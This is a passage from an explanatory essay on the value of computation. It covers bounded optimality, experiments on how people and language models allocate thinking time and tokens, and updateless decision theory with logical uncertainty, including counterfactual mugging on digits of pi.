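V is the program's expected utility over E, a set of situations that the designer considers possible, each with a probability. This standard is achievable. For example, only finitely many programs fit on a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must have the highest expected utility under tournament rules. That program need not include any reasoning about how long to reason.

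Russell and Subramanian apply the idea to a machine that sorts mail by reading postcodes and must send each letter somewhere before the next one arrives. Suppose the designer can install one of two rules. One takes seven seconds and is right 70% of the time, and the other takes five seconds and is right 50% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. The slower rule has a 0.3 probability of finishing in time, so it sorts 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of letters correctly. The faster one sorts 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% correctly, so the designer should install it even though it is less accurate. In simulations, well-chosen sequences of rules, with the quick ones first, did about 7% better than the best single rule at the ideal letter rate.

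It can be worthwhile for a designer to think hard because the result applies to many decisions. Suppose that finding the best program for the pi bet costs 1,000. That is too much to spend on one bet, but over 10,000 similar bets the cost is 0.1 per bet, and a program that runs the quick check gains 1.8 on each. This advantage disappears for a single decision in a single situation. Russell and Subramanian note that in this case bounded optimality is the same as type II rationality.

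The designer has to know which situations are likely, what the outcomes are worth, and how fast and accurate each rule is. Some of this knowledge can come from experience. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2δ.

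Extra computing power can also make up for not knowing the deadline. The designer can write a program that runs, in order, the best programs for deadlines of 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, and gives its best answer so far when time runs out. If the deadline turns out to be t seconds, the series includes a program for a deadline of at least t but less than 2t. Running the series through the end of that program takes less than 4t seconds, so a machine four times as fast will finish it in time. If there is no deadline but the answer loses value at a steady rate, the designer still has to specify how good an answer must be before the program stops.

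But the designer is also a bounded agent, who has to decide how long to work on the design. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) avoids a similar problem by assuming an analyst with unlimited powers, who compares methods of assigning credences to unproved mathematical statements. MacFie admits that no real analyst is like this, but points out that modeling the analyst's own uncertainty would create a regress. Assuming an ideal analyst is a reasonable way to define a standard, though real designers can only approximate it.

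### Rules for when to stop

People don't have designers, but they can follow rules that take almost no effort to apply. The economist Herbert Simon studied agents that deliberate until they find an option that meets a preset "aspiration level", and then take it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues similarly that once you have decided to go to the shop for soap, you usually do best not to reconsider your plan unless you learn something surprising. Hay and colleagues' limit of 1/(4c) − 3 simulations can also serve as a rule, since an agent that has worked it out once only has to count its simulations.

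In these cases, experience or earlier analysis has already done the optimising, and the agent needs to know only that the rule fits the case at hand. But a rule that works well in familiar cases can do badly in a new one. Suppose the pi bettor always runs the quick check and accepts if it gives "even", but a wrong acceptance now loses 100 instead of 12. After "even", accepting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the habit has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−12) − 1 = −7. The full calculation, which costs 4, has an expected utility of 5 − 4 = 1. Here a glance at the stakes would show that the habit doesn't fit, but other changes are harder to notice.

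An agent also needs some way to replace bad rules with better ones, whether it learns from its own experience or developers train it to decide how much to think. If it never tries the longer calculation, it can't discover that the calculation is worth the time.

### Learning which recommendations pay

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) set a standard for agents that learn from a long series of decisions. They argue that no theory could specify the best way to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their standard instead requires the agent to learn to choose well in the long run.

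The agent has a list of hypotheses, each a program that recommends an option for each decision and predicts the reward the agent will get, called its promise. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward, and the agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promises keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

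Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known payment x, which varies from round to round, or a payment equal to a remote binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly x. Since the payment always matches the promise, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, they pay 0.5 on average when it tests these hypotheses, so its estimates must also approach at least 0.5.

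The agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so it must earn the larger of x and 0.5. To do this, it must nearly always take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5. It chooses as if it had a credence of 0.5 in each value of the digit, but never calculates an expected utility.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its budget. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward the agent gets from following its recommendation. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, and soon can't afford to bid that much. One that promises 0.49 gains 0.01 on average. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances, so even an unsuccessful one eventually gets another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards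 zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run.

The agent learns which choices are best through competition between the hypotheses, so it doesn't need to know how reliable any method is. It only needs to know what rewards the hypotheses predicted and what it received. The theory limits how long hypotheses may compute but doesn't deduct anything from the reward for the time they use. One could add such a deduction by treating "run the quick check and follow its result" as an option and subtracting a penalty for computing time from its reward. In a long series of pi bets with unpredictable digits, that option would pay 1.8 on average, and the agent would learn to earn at least that much. However, the agent aims only at the reward in the current round, so it would give no credit to a calculation that mainly helps with later decisions.

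The agent also never has to work out what reward an option it didn't take would have given, which helps when rewards depend on its own choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent would know what it was going to choose. If that was the first option, the second would be worth 1 and it should switch, but if it was the second, that option would be worth 0 and it should switch back. So no such agent can always choose the better option. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, and learns to take the first.

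They note that designing a bounded-optimal agent is generally hard, whereas their construction works for any sequence of decisions. However, its guarantees, like those of logical induction, hold only in the limit. Such an agent's decision to think is justified by a record of similar decisions that turned out well, so it doesn't need a fresh estimate each time. Someone facing an unfamiliar bet that closes tonight has no such record, so they must choose without that justification.

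## Whether people and reasoning models spend thought where it pays

An agent can learn good habits of thinking without calculating the value of a thought. To test whether people and language models have done so, researchers estimate where thinking would help most and compare that with where people and models think most. A close match is evidence that behaviour tracks the value of thinking as the researchers define it, but not that their definition is the right standard of rationality. A mismatch may mean that the agent is thinking badly or that the researchers misjudged the time or effort that thinking takes.

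### Paying to look ahead

Planning normally leaves no record of what a person considered. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) recorded planning by turning each step into a mouse click. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web in three moves and gained or lost points at each position they reached. Each of the web's 16 positions hid −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability. Before moving, participants could click on positions to reveal the numbers, but had to wait three seconds after each click.

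Deciding what to click is the kind of sequential problem Hay and colleagues described, with clicks in place of computations. Callaway and colleagues computed the optimal policy for a range of costs per click and compared it with what 95 participants did.

Participants chose their clicks well but were less good at deciding when to stop. On average they earned 0.92 points per round less than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. About 82% of their clicks were on a route that looked best at the time, compared with 52% for random clicking and between 75% and 100% for the optimal policy. The optimal policy stops mainly when the best route is well ahead of the second best, but this gap affected participants' decisions only about a third as strongly as it affects the policy's.

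Later experiments changed where the large numbers were. In one version, the first positions hid gains or losses of 1 or 2, the last ones hid gains or losses of 9 or 18, and participants could click anywhere. Someone who looks at just one last position before choosing can take the route to it if they see a gain and another route if they see a loss, so the look is worth 1/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 18 = 6.75 points. A look at a first position is worth 0.75. Participants usually did click a last position first. When there was no such reason to start at the end, they mostly worked forwards from the spider. They did this more than the optimal policy would, but lost very little by it.

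Callaway and colleagues also tested the one-step rule, which values each click as if it were the last. It generally earned less than the optimal policy and described people's behaviour poorly. The optimal policy predicted people's clicks better than combinations of familiar rules of thumb did in seven of the eight settings. In one of those seven, a route-planning task with hotel prices, it did so only after the researchers added a preference for planning forwards.

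The researchers estimated the cost of a click from each participant's own behaviour, which again raises the worry that almost any behaviour can look rational if the cost is chosen to fit it. The worry is less serious here because the same cost has to explain both which positions a person clicks and how many, and because the researchers tested the predictions on rounds they had left out of the estimation.

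A bigger limitation for studying uncomputed information is that the clicks revealed new facts rather than consequences of what participants already knew. The revealed numbers also stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them, and they had plenty of practice with immediate feedback. The experiment shows that people can direct a costly search well under these conditions, but not whether they direct their own reasoning equally well.

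### Time spent on chess moves

Chess is a better test of that, because the rules and the position already determine how good each move is. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. They used the chess program Stockfish to find the best move according to a very shallow search and according to a search 15 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. The benefit of computation is how much higher the chance of winning is with the second move than with the first, as judged by the deep search, so it is 0 when both searches choose the same move.

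Players thought longer when the benefit was greater, at every time limit. In ten-minute games, the average move took about 6.7 seconds longer when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was 0. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was modestly stronger among better players.

A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so the researchers also estimated the benefit a player should expect. Suppose one move seems to give a 0.55 chance of winning and another 0.5, but a closer look at the second would show its true chance to be either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. The expected benefit of looking is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.55) = 0.075. If the true chance turns out to be 0.3, the player keeps to the first move and the actual benefit is 0. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did, and it predicted them even in positions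 where the actual benefit was 0. Russek and colleagues still used the deep search to set how uncertain the player should be about each move, so their measure includes some knowledge that players wouldn't have.

Halpern and Pass had suggested measuring what players lose by computing in particular games. The researchers did this by calculating how often players won from positions of similar strength with different amounts of time left. Using up a few seconds matters much more to a player who is about to run out of time than to one with minutes left. Given such losses, players should think longer when the benefit is greater, though the increase should level off, and they should think longer in games with more time. The data showed both patterns.

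Given the measured harm of using up clock time, players should speed up as their clocks run down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game and quicker at both ends. Memorised openings may explain the quick start. The levelling off also has a rival explanation. In many simple tasks, people respond more slowly when there are more options or the choice is harder, and their response times level off in the same way. There is good evidence that chess players spend time roughly where it is useful, but it doesn't show whether they judge usefulness or just react to difficulty.

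A smaller experiment found a similar pattern. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people problems that required planning one to eight subgoals ahead. Participants tended to start with a plan of the minimum depth each problem needed.

### Training a language model to think selectively

A language model reasons by writing text before its answer, and the number of tokens it writes is a convenient measure of how much computing it uses. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the value of computation into training. They scored each piece of reasoning as follows:

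score = log P(right answer, given question and reasoning) − log P(right answer, given question) − γ × number of tokens

P is the model's own probability of producing the right answer, and γ is a penalty per token that the researchers choose. Suppose some reasoning raises P from 0.2 to 0.8, which increases ln P by about 1.39. If a longer version raises P to 0.9, the increase is about 1.50, so the longer version scores higher only if the total penalty for its extra tokens is less than about 0.12.

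The first two terms are a single-case measure of usable information, so the score assumes a logarithmic payoff, whatever the answer will be used for. Computing the score also requires the right answer, which the model doesn't have when it has to decide how long to think. Training is supposed to make up for this. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained the original model on those that scored above the average for that question.

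De Sabbata and colleagues tested two small Llama models on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The larger, with 8 billion parameters, reached 63.5% accuracy with 146 tokens per answer. An earlier method, which selected reasoning only by whether it reached the right answer, gave 61.9% with 215 tokens. The new score therefore led the model to use about a third fewer tokens, with no clear change in accuracy. To check that the models hadn't just learned to write less, the researchers separated the questions a model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. All the methods produced shorter reasoning on the easy questions, but the gap between easy and hard questions was largest with the new score.

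In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to begin each reply with a label that sets how much it will reason: almost not at all, briefly or at length. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on the outputs of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. A correct answer earned up to 1.3 in the first mode, but the reward shrank quickly with length. In the second mode it earned up to 1.2 and the reward shrank more slowly, and in the third it earned 1 at any length. The first mode gave the highest reward for correct replies under about 800 tokens, the second for those between 800 and 3,000, and the third for longer ones. Replies in the two shorter modes counted as wrong if they ran past a fixed limit.

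On a standard set of 500 competition mathematics problems, average response length fell 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. The model saves 1,985 tokens per question and loses an average of 0.014 right answers, so the trade is worthwhile if a right answer is worth less than about 142,000 tokens. The untrained model scored 0.807 when its prompt included the instruction to choose a mode, and compared with that score, the threshold is about 79,000 tokens.

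The model used the first mode mostly on the easiest problems and the third mostly on the hardest. Models trained to use a single mode needed about 27% more tokens for the same accuracy. Without further training, the multi-mode model used 76% fewer tokens than the original on primary-school word problems but only 12% fewer on problems from a hard mathematics competition.

An earlier attempt failed on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model soon chose the same mode for every problem. Correct answers took only about 300 tokens, and extra tokens rarely helped with the problems it couldn't solve, so there was no benefit in distinguishing those problems from the ones it could.

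### Several questions under one budget

In these training methods, each question is a separate task and every right answer counts the same. A harder test is whether a model can decide which questions are worth its effort. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for three questions. The first is worth 2 points and takes 5,000 tokens, and the other two are worth 10 points and take 3,000 tokens each. A model that works through them in order gets 2 points, because it has too few tokens left for either of the others, while one that skips the first question gets 20. When questions share a token budget, thinking about one means giving up the points those tokens could have earned on another.

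Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, set exams of this kind, each with 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, visible points and a single limit on total tokens. They tested five models that they ran themselves, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. None of the seven came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results may not apply to those companies' strongest models.

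The researchers measured how the tokens spent on a question were related to its position in the exam, its difficulty and its points. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly or were exactly reversed, and 0 that they were unrelated. The averages over all seven models were:

| Tokens spent, compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
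| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly took the questions in the order given and used fewer tokens on later ones, especially in long exams. They used more tokens on hard questions when there were few of them, which Fan and colleagues interpret as getting caught up in a question after starting it. The most telling result is that the models didn't respond to how many points a question was worth. A model might not be able to judge in advance how many tokens a question will take, but the points were printed beside each question. The researchers had assigned them at random, so even a model that knew nothing about the questions' difficulty would have done better, on average, by starting with those worth the most.

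To test whether the models chose good questions, the researchers gave each model every question separately, with a limit of 40,960 tokens, and calculated each question's points per token for that model. In the ten-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions a model worked on had a 59% overlap with those offering the most points per token, exactly what chance would give, and a 76% overlap with the earliest questions. About 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong even with the high limit, though one failed attempt doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve the question.

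Telling the models to plan their token use helped them spread tokens across more questions. In the 20-question exams, the share of questions that the five smaller models seriously attempted rose from 40% to 54%. But they still worked largely in the order given, and the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

The researchers also put the hard questions first while giving the easy ones more points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to follow the printed order, and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy questions came first. The other five models mostly scored about the same in both orders. In a separate test on predicting the output of short programs, the models again followed the printed order and almost ignored the point values.

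With five questions, the models did 2.6 percentage points better on average when they divided the token budget themselves than when each question was asked separately with an equal share. With 20 questions, all seven models did worse when dividing the budget themselves, by an average of 5 points. Part of that loss may come from having so many questions in one prompt rather than from how the models divided their tokens.

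These results are compatible with the savings that Kassenaar and colleagues achieved. Their model learned from rewards that favored matching its effort to each question, and it never had to give up one question for another. Fan and colleagues tested existing models without training them for the exam. They cite ROI-Reasoning, a method that trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared limit, but the models must take the questions in a fixed order.

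## Decisions better made before computing

Even a correct calculation that uses no resources can make an agent worse off if someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do with the result. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Vladimir Nesov introduced it on LessWrong in 2009 with a coin toss, and later replaced the coin with a digit of pi.

### A mugging that turns on a digit of pi

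A reliable predictor picks a remote digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it is even, the predictor pays the agent 10,000, provided the agent would have paid the 100 if the digit had been odd. The agent knows these rules. The digit is a logical coin, a mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss because nobody involved has computed it yet.

Before anyone calculates the digit, the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each parity. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. Paying remains the better policy unless the credence in "odd" exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99.

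Now suppose the agent calculates the digit first and then does whatever is best given what it knows. If the digit is odd, paying just loses 100, so the agent refuses. The predictor foresees this and pays nothing when the digit is even. The agent therefore gets 0 in both cases, and its free and correct calculation has lowered its expected utility by 4,950.

Declining to calculate isn't enough to avoid the loss. The predictor asks for money only when the digit is odd, so the request reveals the parity. To get the 4,950, the agent has to be willing to pay even when it knows the digit is odd.

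### The premise of Good's theorem that fails

Good's proof that free information never lowers expected utility assumes the agent can choose the best option separately for each possible result. Here, the best options are a policy of paying if the digit is even, which yields 10,000, and refusing if it is odd, which yields 0. They average 5,000, while a policy of paying without calculating averages 4,950, so the formula gives calculating a value of 50. But an agent that would refuse if the digit were odd can't collect the 10,000 when it is even.

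The proof assumes that what an agent gets after one result doesn't depend on what it would have done after another. This is part of the premise that learning changes neither the facts nor the payoffs. The predictor violates this assumption because it responds to the agent's whole policy. An agent that could calculate the digit and pay anyway would lose nothing by calculating.

A version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor has the same structure. A predictor puts 10,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. An open box always holds 100. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out whether the closed box is full. Once it knows, taking both boxes always gets it 100 more, so it takes both. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation but can tell that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty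 and the agent gets 100. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) explains that the agent does better if it settles on taking one box before it simulates the predictor, because it then gets 10,000.

This is easier to accept than paying in the mugging, because the agent that ignores its calculation ends up richer. In the mugging, an agent that pays loses 100 and would have received the 10,000 only in a case that is mathematically impossible.

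### The case for updateless choice

An agent chooses updatelessly if, after learning a fact, it still follows the policy that looked best before it learned that fact. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory based on this idea in 2009. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* gives one reason to choose this way. An agent that uses causal or evidential decision theory, the two most common, refuses to pay when the predictor asks, but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand, so it has a reason to change how it makes decisions.

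Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the updateless rule as

π* = the policy π that maximises E_p(u, given that the agent's policy is π)

where p is the agent's prior, its credences before it observed anything. They prove that an agent following this rule never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its payoffs depend only on how it behaves. The proof is short. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and so does equally well.

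Vladimir Slepnev extended the argument to mathematics in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). He imagined an AI that can't yet compute the digit and has to write a program to face the predictor on its behalf. The program will have all the computing power it needs, and the AI receives whatever the program earns. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins 10,000 if the digit is even and loses 100 if it is odd. An AI with a credence of 0.5 should accept that bet, so it should write a program that pays even if the program finds the digit's parity as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI should do whatever it would have committed itself to doing, it should also pay when it faces the predictor directly.

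The argument is convincing for an agent that hasn't calculated the digit and can still make a binding commitment or write its successor. It is weaker for an agent that already knows the digit is odd and never had the chance to do either, because that agent can agree that a commitment would have been wise and still see no reason to act as if it had made one.

### One's place among possible worlds

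In the discussion under Slepnev's post, Nesov gave a reason for treating the digit differently from a coin. In his account, an updateless agent has a fixed collection of possible worlds. If it opens a box and finds it empty, it learns only that it is in one of the worlds where the box is empty. The worlds with a full box are still in the collection and matter as much as before. So it is still a good trade to pay 100 in a world where a coin landed one way to gain 10,000 in a world where it landed the other way.

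The agent can learn from a calculation which worlds are in the collection. If the digit is odd, every working calculator in every possible world will show this, and there is no possible world in which the agent receives the 10,000. Nesov therefore tentatively answered that the agent should not pay in the logical version. He added that an agent can foresee how each possible result would change its assessment of a policy, but said he didn't know how it should balance those assessments.

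Another participant had seen no reason to treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. If a safe contains a record of some ordinary fact, and the combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, not knowing the answer feels just like not knowing what is in the safe. Nesov answered that not knowing a mathematical fact resembles not knowing what all the possible worlds are like, but differs from not knowing which of them one is in.

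Whether the distinction matters depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that cares only about the actual world has reason to refuse in both the coin and digit cases, because the other outcome didn't happen. If the agent instead cares about each alternative in proportion to an earlier credence, it can care about alternatives that turn out to be impossible. The distinction supports paying in the coin case and refusing in the digit case only if the agent cares about all logically possible worlds and no others.

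### Dai's bargaining problem

Slepnev was responding to Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, in which two agents would both gain from a deal that one of them later has no reason to keep. One agent wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as many staples as possible. A powerful being gives one of them control of the universe, depending on the millionth digit of pi:

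| | Digit odd | Digit even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent in control | paperclip agent | staple agent |
| The universe can produce | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

Each agent gets control only when the universe is better suited to the other's goal. Before they know the digit, both would agree that whoever gets control should hand it to the other. For the paperclip agent, this agreement raises the expected number of paperclips from ½ × 10¹⁰ to ½ × 10²⁰.

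But the paperclip agent has control and has already checked that the digit is odd. The staple agent asks it to honour the deal they would have made before they knew this. If it did, it would lose 10¹⁰ paperclips and gain none. Even from its point of view before checking, it should agree only if the staple agent would have handed over control had the digit been even.

Nesov first argued that the paperclip agent should keep control, because both agents can find out the digit and should use what they both know. Dai asked what the agent should do if, before it could compute the digit, someone offered to replace it with an agent that would hand over control. Accepting seems right given the agent's credences before it computes the digit. Nesov changed his mind more than once and ended up unsure. He was troubled that learning the digit, whether it is odd or even, seems to remove the chance of getting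 10²⁰ of anything. Dai was also unsure, but he thought the right answer was clearer in Agent Simulates Predictor.

Dai compares this with two people negotiating over the goals of an AI they are building together. They could agree now on how much weight to give each person's goals, but the weights may look wrong once they know how powerful the AI is and how easily it can achieve each goal. They could instead let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more, but by then the facts may favour one person so strongly that a compromise both would have welcomed earlier is no longer attractive.

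### Supposing that the digit is odd

Suppose the digit is even. To decide whether to pay, the predictor must work out what the agent would do if the digit were odd. One commenter under Slepnev's post argued that this question has no answer for an agent that checks the digit correctly, because the check would show that the digit is even.

The predictor could simulate the agent, tell the simulated agent that the digit is odd, and see whether it pays. But if the agent checks the digit and finds that it is even, it knows it is in the simulation, and it pays. If it finds that the digit is odd, it knows the request is real, and it refuses. It therefore gets 10,000 when the digit is even and 0 when it is odd, for an expected utility of 5,000. This is 50 more than it would get by always paying, which is exactly the value Good's formula gave for calculating.

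Calculating first hurts only if the predictor also changes the result of the agent's check. For example, the predictor could replace the part of the agent's program that computes the digit with one that always returns "odd". This replacement is easy to define if the program has a single, clearly marked routine for computing digits. It is much harder to define if the agent can reach the result in many ways, and harder still if the supposition is that 2 + 2 = 5, which would affect almost everything the agent knows about numbers.

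Another suggestion in the same discussion was to compare the lengths of proofs. There may be a short proof from the agent's program that it pays if the digit is odd. A proof that it refuses if the digit is odd might have to calculate the digit, show that it is even, and derive the refusal from the contradiction. The predictor would use the shorter proof and treat the agent as one that pays. This gives the intuitive answer, but it fails if the parity also has a very short proof. One reply was that a fact may count as a logical coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. On that view, the agent need not pay when the coin is as simple as 2 + 2 = 4.

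### Which calculations to ignore

An updateless agent also needs to know which earlier state of ignorance to decide from. Dai asked what deal the paperclip agent would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that goes back that far may have no sensible credences to base a decision on.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that an agent inherit its creators' uncertainty as a "logical prior", a fixed set of credences about mathematical facts they couldn't compute. This suits an AI meant to carry out its designers' plans, but it is less clear which earlier credences a person should use.

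According to the notes, the agent must also calculate a digit when someone offers an ordinary bet on it. Ignoring every calculation would lose it the 5 that calculating is worth in the original pi bet. The proposed remedy is to choose a program instead of an act, as in Halpern and Pass, but to evaluate every program by the inherited credences. By those credences, the best program for the pi bet is "calculate the digit and accept if it is even", and the best for the mugging is "pay if asked". The agent can therefore do the calculations in its chosen program without letting them change its choice of program.

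To get the credences, the workshop's participants gave weights to several theories of arithmetic, some of them inconsistent. One theory might consist of the usual axioms plus the claim that the digit is even. The agent samples valid proofs in each theory, with probabilities that depend on their length, and uses them to estimate what each program would earn. An inconsistent theory can prove anything, so the estimates are sensible only if proofs of absurd conclusions are long enough to be sampled rarely. Whoever chooses the prior decides how much weight each theory gets.

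Demski and colleagues give an example that helps show which information an agent should ignore. A predictor tosses a coin whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent first sees some practice tosses of the coin. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, and pay only if the estimate is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Ideally, an agent would treat its calculations the same way, ignoring a result only when someone's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done after a different result.

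### Garrabrant's two obstacles

Logical induction is a natural basis for such a theory because it provides credences about uncomputed facts, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows why it isn't enough.

One obstacle is that an agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take. Suppose an agent can take 5 or 10 and chooses whichever has the higher expected utility according to a logical inductor. A trader with most of the money in the inductor's market could bet that taking 10 would yield nothing, with the bet void if the agent takes 5. The agent then takes 5, so the trader loses nothing, and the same thing can happen in every later round.

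Garrabrant considers making the agent take any act to which the inductor assigns a probability below some small number ε. The agent then sees what happens when it takes 10, and eventually takes 10 in nearly every round. But one of the acts it tries could be disastrous. An act taken as an experiment may also have different effects from the same act taken deliberately, especially if someone is predicting the agent.

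Suppose the agent also receives a bonus of 100 times the inductor's credence that it will take 5. An agent that predictably takes 5 gets about 105, while one that predictably takes 10 gets only a little over 10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will experiment, so the bonus is the same whichever act the agent tries. In each round, taking 10 appears to yield 5 more, so the agent learns to take 10 and loses nearly all of the bonus.

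The other obstacle is that a logical inductor cannot be updateless about computations. In Garrabrant's example, the agent knows a bit that is 0 or 1, and a much more powerful predictor gives each value a probability of 1/2. The agent again takes 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it also receives 100 times the predictor's credence that it would take 5 if the bit were 0. The best policy is to take 10 when the bit is 1 and 5 when it is 0, which yields 110 or 5, an average of 57.5. An agent that acts on its knowledge of the bit takes 10 in both cases and gets only 10. When the bit is 0, it has no reason to accept 5, and when the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit were 0.

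Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. If someone sometimes declines to answer questions when they have nothing to hide, declining reveals less when they do have something to hide. Poker players also have to consider what their play with one hand reveals about how they play others. These everyday cases are a good reason to take the problem seriously, even if nobody ever meets a predictor who bets on digits of pi.

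With ordinary uncertainty, an agent could solve the problem by going back to its prior and choosing a policy that specifies an act for each value of the bit. A logical inductor's credences don't come from conditioning a prior, so it has no suitable prior to go back to. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to supply one. The resulting agent was updateless about which logical theory is true, but not about the results of computations.

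### Choosing a policy at an early stage

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) had already named policy selection as a promising research direction. Demski combines it with logical induction. To make decision n, the agent first runs the inductor to an earlier stage, f(n), and uses the inductor's credences at that stage to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later credences as input and returns an act. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n and applies the policy to the resulting credences.

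In the mugging, the agent learns to pay as long as computing the digit is too hard for the inductor at stage f(n). In the pi bet, it can choose a policy of accepting the bet if its later credence in "even" is high enough. The method also succeeds in Agent Simulates Predictor if the predictor has enough computing power to follow the agent's choice of policy.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it includes no rule for choosing f. If stage f(n) comes late, the inductor may already have worked out the digit, in which case the agent will refuse to pay. If it comes early, the agent can pay even when the digit is easy to compute, but it chooses its policy with cruder credences. Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could choose how to use stage f(n) by consulting a still earlier stage, f(f(n)). But the agent would then need a reason to trust that stage, much as an agent deciding how long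 to think must also decide how long to spend on that decision.

Policy selection also fails in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows it up if the agent crosses as an experiment but not if it crosses deliberately. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would in fact lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a claim is true if provable, one can prove the claim. The agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and it stops crossing except as an experiment. Choosing an early stage only delays this, because f(n) grows and the inductor eventually finds the proof.

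Two years later, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, still listed updateless choice about logical facts as a major open problem.

### Updating on some facts and not others

Being updateless also has drawbacks. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, its author argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments. One reason is that they can remain stuck with a bad prior. For example, an agent whose earliest credence in "odd" was 0.999 would value paying at 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −89.9, and would keep refusing even after better reasoning had moved its credence to 0.5. Another reason is that agents with different priors may commit to policies that work badly together. If two bargainers each resolve to accept no less than 60% of a prize, neither gets anything.

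Since 2023, several researchers have looked for a compromise. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes approaches in which an agent lets some of its probabilities change without fully updating on its evidence. One of these is Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), which divides the prior into hypotheses and treats the choice of policy as a bargain between them. If there is no agreement, the agent updates in the usual way. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains compared with updating.

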